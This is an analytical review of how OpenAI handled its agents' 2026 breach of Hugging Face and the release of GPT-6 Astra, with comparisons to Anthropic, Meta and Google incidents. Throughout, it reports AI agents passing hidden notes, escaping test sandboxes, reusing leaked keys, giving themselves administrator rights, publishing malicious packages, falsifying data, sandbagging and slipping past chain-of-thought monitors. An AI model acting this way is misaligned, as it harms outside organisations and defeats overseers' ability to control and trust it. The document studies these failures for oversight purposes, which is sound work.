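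Even without an answer, OpenAI could then have restarted cautiously by running a few agents at first, having someone read their logs, and stopping the test at the first sign of internet access. The agents' first confirmed break-in at an outside application came about 32 hours after they regained internet access, and the leak at Hugging Face came about 76 hours after they regained it. A person checking the logs once a day would have had a fair chance of catching the agents.

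Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, makes a similar point in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026). He regards analysing agents' logs as basic practice and is puzzled that leading developers don't do it. OpenAI did monitor chains of thought, but it concentrated on agents that write code for its staff and paid less attention to research tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, so the real warning might have come later or been less clear.

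Better escalation might not have been enough. The staff who knew about the board on 27 June thought the test could continue, and if they had passed on that judgement with the facts, their leaders might well have agreed. They also needed criteria, agreed in advance, for which behaviour is serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI now plans to set such criteria and to make clear who decides when to pause and restore activity. It says agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder asks how an intruder got in and closes that route, while somebody who studies model behaviour would be more likely to ask what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone who studies model behaviour taking part in the July response.

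Warnings from outside OpenAI could also stall. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes a bug that would have let an attacker read a user's private chats on a compromised device. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported it in September. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report sat in OpenAI's official channel until he wrote to friends at the company and to its head of security. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the bug. A reporting system that depends on knowing the right person will miss some warnings, both from strangers and from colleagues on other teams.

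### OpenAI's account and its critics

Critics find the decisions in May and June harder to excuse than the hasty repair in July. Staff noticed the messages at least twice, let the agents continue, and did not get the news to the people who later had to decide on the restart. The critics accept that a company might overlook something among so many agents, but they see the staff's response as a failure of security culture.

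They have also compared the wording of OpenAI's two texts. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post, as the critics quote it, says they "should have triggered" one. Only "should" amounts to admitting a mistake, since "could" is compatible with the on-call staff having made a reasonable decision with what they knew. The difference may only be an accident of drafting.

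A more serious gap is that the technical report barely describes what OpenAI's employees were thinking. It follows the agents almost minute by minute but doesn't explain why it made sense to someone on 27 June to let the test run. Allspaw would have a reviewer ask this, and the answer would affect the remedy. If the staff had no rule to follow, OpenAI needs to write one. If they had seen too many false alarms, it needs better alerts, and if they were afraid to hold up a test, a new rule might not help much.

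OpenAI says the report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing the processes and working practices behind its response. So in August it had a detailed explanation of what its agents did but only a partial one of its own decisions.

OpenAI and its critics also disagree about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The critics reply that these conditions tend to occur together. They argue that because developers will always set some impossible tasks by mistake and OpenAI trains its models to be persistent, some agents will look for help, and some of those will find each other.

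OpenAI's own dates support the critics on this. Agents started a message board in May, were coordinating on a second server in June, and built another board the day after the tests resumed in July. Attacks by hundreds of agents on another company may be rare, but agents had repeatedly set up the kind of messaging that made this one possible. Anyone who knew on 5 July about the May and June episodes would have had good reason to expect the messaging to return.

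OpenAI had a reason to restart the tests soon. It uses them to find out how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are and what safeguards the model needs, so a long halt would have left it knowing less about its most capable models. But this didn't justify restarting the tests without someone watching them.

### Did a launch hurry the restart?

On 9 July, two days after the restart, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents in the attack, to the public. OpenAI does not connect the two events in either of its texts, and neither does the New York Times in its report, so the timing alone does not show that the launch hurried the decision. OpenAI's only explanation for resuming the tests is that the fixes were in place.

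The dates don't show whether the coming launch led OpenAI to resume so quickly, either. OpenAI uses ExploitGym before releases to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it may have wanted results before the launch. But results from a test that restarted on 7 July would have come very late for a launch on 9 July. METR had already published its evaluation of Sol by then, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model.

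The evidence of release pressure at OpenAI in general is stronger. The New York Times saw emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures, and that it dismissed other staff concerns about monitoring or was slow to respond to them.

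OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had also seen messages. The exchange shows executives putting a release date ahead of better monitoring of tests, which is what OpenAI most needed after the restart.

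David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, described similar pressure in The Atlantic. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his claim that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he considers necessary. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

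These accounts make it more plausible that release pressure affected the restart, but they don't show that it did. The pressure could also have had an effect without anyone mentioning the launch. If a company is used to keeping its tests on schedule, staff will tend to restart them as soon as a patch is in, without being told to.

To find out, someone would need the records of the decision on 7 July, showing who approved the restart, what they had been told, and which deadlines they had in mind. Those records may become public. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the breach, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

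Whatever the reason for the quick restart, it meant that OpenAI launched Sol without information it could have had. By then, agents in its tests had been back on the internet for at least a day without the company knowing. OpenAI created a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym only after the incident. The test showed that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools. That is reassuring about the products people use, though it is OpenAI's own measurement and came after the launch. If the July responders had asked what the agents were doing on the message board, OpenAI would have had a reason to run that test before 9 July, or to delay the launch until it had.

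## Did the review of the Hugging Face breach change the release of GPT-6 Astra?

The review changed how OpenAI tested and monitored GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, but OpenAI did not wait for the review to finish. The company had not yet explained why its staff let the agents continue in May and June, and was still looking for other incidents from those months.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, 45 days after it traced the attack to its own agents and eight days after it published its report.

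| Date in 2026 | Review of the breach | Development and release of Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents and blocks the test they were taking | |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the research model behind most of the attack, and its relatives | |
| 7 August | | Cannot rule out that Astra's cyber abilities are "critical"; pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules |
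| 18 August | Announces that it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Many Astra jobs still paused |
| 26 August | Publishes its report, with part of the review still open | Largest planned RL run still on hold |
| 28 August | | Restarts that run |
| 1 September | | Rates Astra Critical for cyber risk and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | | Starts the release |

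### How long was the delay?

OpenAI writes in its post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It doesn't give the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned Astra was released.

The delay to training is easier to see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account. Right after the breach, the company stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then checked the other jobs one by one. The two-week pause in RL covered some of Astra's training. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety work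 first. This restart was much more careful than the one in early July.

The hold on the largest RL run ended only six days before Astra's release, but it probably did little to delay the release because that run was for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI also took nine days to shut down every version of the research model. According to OpenAI, staff had stopped all jobs that used this family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running models derived from the research model. Staff then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. A developer has to know which models are related to the one in an incident before it can decide which releases the incident affects. OpenAI was still completing its list of related models more than a week after it had identified the model responsible.

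OpenAI had reasons to hurry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to push for a speedy rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios describes this as the model that had just hacked Hugging Face, so it was presumably not Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Yet OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, which limited what it could sell at launch.

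### Which changes came from the breach?

OpenAI had a separate reason to tighten its safeguards. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical for cyber risk if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) linked the slower release to this finding.

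The framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI would therefore have had to tighten security for Astra even if its agents had never breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, so the measures it took in the 17 days before that were a response to the breach. The reasons for later changes are harder to separate. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the breach and its conclusion about Astra as grounds for slowing down, but on 1 September it attributed the two-week pause to the breach.

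| Area | Changes after the breach | Changes because of Astra's abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | Stronger barriers around untrusted code, with separate layers of network control | The strictest barriers for all Astra work; encrypted copies of the model |
| Monitoring | All RL training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | All use of Astra with tools, first inside OpenAI and later by customers |
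| Training | More reward for stopping safely at a broken task; lessons in distrusting unauthorised instructions | Firmer refusal of harmful cyber requests |
| Access | No change | Advanced cyber features for a few testers at first |

The clearest example of a finding that led to a fix is that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had not covered the tests in which the attack began. Closing that gap takes a lot of computing power, since OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much as the activity they watch.

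The restriction on cyber features and the training in refusals have less to do with the review. Both protect against people who would use Astra to attack others, but in July no person had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The extent of the review's effect on Astra's other training is less clear. By late August OpenAI had searched millions of past training and test runs for misbehaviour. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data through unofficial channels. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the timestamp. OpenAI writes that training rewarded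 the model in cases like this. That is good evidence that these rewards were a contributing cause, though OpenAI describes no experiment in which it retrained a model without such episodes.

These findings suggest remedies, such as rewarding a model when it admits that a task is broken. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that many of its advances were already going into its "next generation of models", but it did not name Astra. It had also been developing many of the methods well before the breach. Astra's training was probably nearly over by the time the review had produced much that OpenAI could use, so later models could benefit more. Of the tests OpenAI published on 3 September, it built two after Astra's training had ended.

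### Testing Astra for the July behaviour

OpenAI stated on 7 August and again on 1 September that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. That is true of the released model. But on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, agents running on another internal model from Astra's family found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

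OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a relative of Astra had misbehaved, and Axios reported it the same day. The September post did not mention this. OpenAI adds that the relative had different post-training from Astra. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", but it doesn't say whether Astra was one of them.

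A developer in this position has to test whether the new model behaves like the related model. OpenAI did, and published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks that accompanied the release. In one test, researchers took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind that had led agents to the message board in July, and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

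In another test, an agent without internet access could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol and Astra both nearly always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

OpenAI designed both tests around what it had learned from the July attack, so they are the best evidence that the review's findings affected the release. But tests modelled on a past incident may miss a different kind of failure. OpenAI acknowledged this on 9 September, six days after launch, when it revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures in a test does not mean a model is reliable elsewhere.

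The test with the planted answer also reproduces only part of what happened in July. It measures whether a model will attack a planted target to get an answer it lacks, but most of the July agents already had a way to produce the answers and were working with hundreds of other agents.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and the July agents had used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face.

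Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the time was short and Astra often remarked in its chain of thought that it was being tested.

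The monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the breach relies partly on the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI points out that its monitors also see the model's actions, which would often be enough to reveal something highly destructive. But it says that if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

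### The UK government's simulation

Astra did much worse in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had already seen models exceed their instructions in tests with live internet access, behaviour it calls "possible, sustained, and new". Of the 19 events it identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another developer's models.

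AISI tested Astra on a simulated cybersecurity challenge that was difficult, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the challenge and carried out malicious actions against software projects on the simulated internet, such as contributing harmful code or inventing identities to win developers' trust. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

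Astra could not reach any real system, and other AI models wrote all the responses it saw. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card. AISI also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

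*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 28 September) reports AISI's later figures for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the gap, because the figures count completed attacks. But the order was reversed in OpenAI's own test, where Sol attacked the planted system in more than half of the runs and Astra left it alone. Astra had apparently learned to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut but not all of them.

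OpenAI knew about AISI's first results when it released Astra, because it included them in the system card. It could argue that customers would use the model with filters and monitoring that the test left out. It could also point out that clear instructions reduced the behaviour to 2 in 500, though this helps less when someone forgets to give those instructions.

### What the report left unfinished

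In July OpenAI had promised a technical report "once the review is complete", as Fortune quoted it. The report of 26 August came out earlier than that. OpenAI was still working on several things:

- its review of how staff had handled the warnings before the attack, and of the working practices behind their decisions
- rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and how urgently
- rules on which teams must respond, who may stop a run, who approves a restart and who decides when to tell affected outsiders
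- tools to halt one type of test across the whole company, including automatically if staff don't answer an alert
- automated, continuous attacks on its own research systems to check that the new barriers hold.

OpenAI lists all of these except the review of earlier warnings under "Changes made" in its action plan, but describes them as things it "is developing" or "will" do. A reader who skims the headings could easily mistake the plan for a record of finished work.

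OpenAI had an interim rule for the most serious alerts. These go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June to stop it, if the alert had counted as serious enough. So OpenAI had fixed part of its decision process before it released Astra, though it had not explained what went wrong in that process.

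If responders in June were reluctant to hold up a test, managers deciding on Astra's launch could have been reluctant to delay it, and the 30-minute rule does not address that reluctance.

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run two days after publishing this list. Before the restart, it set new security requirements for the run, which it had failed to do in July. But it had not yet decided on a general rule for who approves a restart after agents misbehave.

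Outside readers noticed that the organisational part of the review was thin. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds useful practical steps in the action plan but little deep reflection, and objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary. The press also learned the story in pieces. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI staff had revealed the activity in May at Black Hat, a security conference, before the report appeared.

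### Incidents that came to light in September

Several more incidents became public in the weeks after the launch, and most had begun before OpenAI fixed anything. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the dates.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, a week after Astra's release. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September after a telephone call with Altman, and said OpenAI had taken too long.

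The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. It found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

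The Australian and Canadian events show that the August report, whose list of events has no entry for 18 June, covered only part of the problem. Because they happened before the July attack, they aren't evidence that OpenAI failed to learn from it. In late September, Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how OpenAI's agents had used the internet in training and tests.

The delay in telling Australia is different because it began after the breach and continued after the report. OpenAI had already recognised in its plan that somebody had to be responsible for notifying affected outsiders. When Astra came out, the Australian government still did not know that an OpenAI agent had been in its portal.

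### A new pause and a cancelled launch

The incident of 20 September is the strongest sign that OpenAI missed a lesson. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past the limits on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening this kind of barrier, and in August it had described network controls designed so that one compromised job could not open a route to the internet. The public account doesn't show whether the agent found a flaw that nobody could have expected or OpenAI failed to test the barrier well enough.

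OpenAI's response had changed a great deal since July. It stopped the affected run, and by 25 September it had announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the incidents on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

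It is unclear whether the pause has ended. The Associated Press timeline, which runs to 23 October, doesn't mention a resumption, but it doesn't mention the pause either. OpenAI kept working on products based on Astra. On 29 September it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", agents that run all the time on the released model.

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Associated Press reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment".

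The July agents had failed in the same way, and OpenAI had focused on this behaviour after the breach. The review may therefore have helped to stop the launch, but the published accounts do not show that it did. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so the improvement it had measured in one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

### Did OpenAI learn enough before the release?

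OpenAI's defenders can point to a large change within 45 days. In early July the company patched a server and resumed its tests within two days. After the breach it paused training for two weeks, rebuilt much of its research environment, tested Astra for the behaviour seen in the attack and withheld features it wanted to sell. Within another month it shelved a model that failed tests for that behaviour. A company that regarded the review as a formality would hardly have made these sacrifices.

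Critics can reply that the Critical rating would have forced many of the changes anyway, and that OpenAI decided to release Astra too early. OpenAI launched the model while it was still asking why staff had let the agents continue in the spring, and before it had told Australia about the Medicare portal. Outside experts had eight days before the release to read two long reports, which was too little time to propose another test and have OpenAI run it.

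The evidence supports the defenders' view of the technical work and the critics' view of the organisation. OpenAI used its findings about the agents to develop monitoring and tests in time for Astra, although AISI's results suggest the tests were too narrow. It hadn't finished examining its own decisions, and the slow notice to Australia suggests this had consequences. The Critical rating explains part of the delay, so the breach alone might have caused a shorter one. Estimating how much shorter would require the launch date OpenAI had in mind on 19 July and its records of who agreed to the new date and why.

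## What have other developers done when an incident fell close to a release?

Anthropic and xAI each released a model before they had fully explained a recent incident. Google and Meta also released models soon after disclosing an incident, but the public reports are too brief to show whether a review affected either release. OpenAI did better in 2025, when it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o and explained the fault before its next launch.

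The table shows the number of days from discovery to the next release. For Meta and Google, the count starts at disclosure because the Associated Press, the source for both incidents, gives no discovery date.

| Incident | Discovery | Public account | Next release | Days between | What the review changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: an update makes GPT-4o too flattering, April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April and 2 May | GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, 14 May | 17 | Earlier version restored; behaviour problems can block a launch |
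| xAI: Grok posts antisemitic messages, July 2025 | 8 July | 12 July | Grok 4, 9 July | 1 | Faulty instructions and old code removed |
| Anthropic: models break into three organisations, from April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 0 | No known change to Opus 5 |
| Anthropic: the same breaches, and one from January 2026 | 24 July; the fourth in August | 31 August and 9 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 39 from the first discovery | Isolation, monitoring, rules for test partners, pre-release tests |
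| Meta: a model breaks into a company | Not given | 5 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 10 August | 5 | Not given |
| Google: a Gemini model breaks into three companies, May 2026 | Not given | 18 September | Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September | 12 | Not given |

The length of time between an incident and a release proves little about the quality of the review. Engineers can find and undo some faults within hours, and staff with a longer interval may have spent it on the launch instead of the review.

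The table also leaves out undisclosed incidents. Anthropic looked for its breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Google confirmed its own after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. A developer that never searched its records would not appear in the table and might look safer than one that searched.

### Anthropic found three breaches on the day it released Opus 5

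OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff found possible cases on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July they had identified three breaches, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that day.

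The breaches all began in exercises supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers. In these exercises, a model must break into a made-up company's systems to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the made-up one and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an application that had nothing to do with the exercise.

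On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations about the breaches, but it could not reach the third at first. It told the public on 30 July, so customers had been able to use Opus 5 for six days before they could learn of the breaches.

Opus 5 was not involved in the incidents, and Anthropic had a reasonable argument that they had little relevance to ordinary customers. The tests ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models. When Anthropic later ran Opus 5's filters on the records of the three breaches, the filters blocked each breach near the start.

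But filters don't show how the model itself would behave, and Anthropic had no good test of that in July. It later built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, and Opus 5 did so in 31%. The true rates could be lower, because another AI model steered each run to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 also took harmful actions only after it had correctly said that the setting was simulated.

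Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 47 days after it released Opus 5. Nobody could have produced them in a day, so Anthropic could have had them before the launch only by postponing it. Outsiders can't judge the decision not to postpone without knowing whether the people who approved the launch had heard about the breaches by then.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the models behave. It reasoned that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because Anthropic had told them they were offline. It also noted that the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped when it realised its target was real, and expressed "cautious optimism".

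By the end of August Anthropic had changed its mind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

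The new evidence came mostly from resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after changing what it could see, and watched whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also took single pieces of evidence from the incident and showed them on their own to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

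Resampling also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account, that the research model had stopped its attack. When the model was restarted from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5% of reruns, so the run that had reassured Anthropic was probably a lucky one.

The July account described most of the events accurately but was mistaken about their cause. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack also got the cause wrong. If Anthropic had closed its review on 30 July, it would have repaired the test environment and had little reason to change how it trained its models.

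Anthropic blames the shallow first analysis partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure was right, because the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions and needed to secure their systems. But Anthropic could have met that need by publishing the dates and the impact while leaving the models' motives open. It said that the account reflected its current understanding, but readers were likely to remember the conclusion better than the caveat.

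### Incidents that the first search missed

Anthropic's internal search in July covered 141,006 test runs, chosen with the help of an AI agent. In August, before METR had started its outside inquiry, staff gathering records to share with METR found a set of runs with internet access that the agent had missed. The set included a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

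Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including records from RL and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four breaches and nothing else as severe.

The Office of Representative Casar in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic, criticising how long all this had taken to begin. It objected that the earliest breach then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January breach strengthens this criticism because Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

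Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less severe cases. Models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on an outside server through a basic flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic told the White House and each US agency involved.

One of these cases shows the limits of the July fixes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, some in May and some in August, and the State Department processed none of them. By August, Anthropic had found the breaches in its cyber tests and was tightening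 those tests, but an agent with a broken task and a live internet connection can cause trouble in an ordinary test too.

The other case unfolded over nearly three months. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had caught the tip, so no investigator acted on it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

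Anthropic had taken only three days to begin notifying the organisations affected by the July breaches. The nine-day delay over the false tip may reflect its lower severity, but the police could judge the tip's importance better than Anthropic.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This fits the cause much better than a fix limited to cyber tests. Anthropic made the change about eleven weeks after it learned of the first breaches, and by then it had released two more Claude models, Fable 5.1 and, on 22 September, Opus 5.5.

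### What changed before Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its fixes. By then it had built a monitor for when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and paused the riskier kinds of RL for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks still had to be checked by hand.

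Anthropic also asked its test partners to follow new rules that address what went wrong. Before every evaluation, partners should check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model that it "should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it can't. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, while a false claim of being offline gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds isn't real.

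At the same time, Anthropic described other improvements that it had begun before it knew about any of the breaches, so the review can't have prompted them. In April it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Also in April, it started a large security effort and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These measures took substantial resources and may well have prevented worse incidents.

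The findings did inform Anthropic's tests of the new models. The system card for Fable 5.1 and the closely related Mythos 5.1 includes results on biased reasoning, Anthropic's later name for a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. Fable 5.1 still sometimes reasoned this way, but much less often than older models.

It is harder to credit the review with the improvement itself. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents, and it attributes the lower rates to training changes made for other reasons. Results from the simulations were also mixed for the new generation. Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out of its test environment in coding tasks, where Mythos 5 had tried in 59% of runs, but it did something severely harmful in 33% of runs of the simulated hacking exercise, slightly more often than Opus 5.

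The new monitors were still being verified when Fable 5.1 came out. On 9 September Anthropic reported that the monitor that blocks actions during a run had reliably caught the behaviour seen in the breaches. A second kind of monitor, which reads records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing in its chain of thought that nothing was real, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

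On 31 August, Anthropic listed among its improvements that it had extended after-the-event monitoring to most internal use of its agents. Nine days later, it disclosed that the same kind of monitor could be persuaded not to raise an alarm, and said it was running an additional monitor while it worked on a fix. This finding would have been more useful before the launch.

### The decision behind Mythos 5

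The most valuable finding in Anthropic's September assessment concerns a choice its staff made between two trained versions of Mythos 5 before release. Training for the first version included some tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions.

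The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff also had weak evidence that the extra tasks made a model lazy. They found the second version much more pleasant to use, expected customers to agree, and released it. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and that it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

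Anthropic tested this explanation by taking a copy of the model from midway through RL and continuing its training with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Because the researchers started midway, they did not have to repeat the whole training, and they finished within seven weeks of discovering the breaches. A developer with the right saved copies can therefore examine one possible cause in training fairly soon after an incident.

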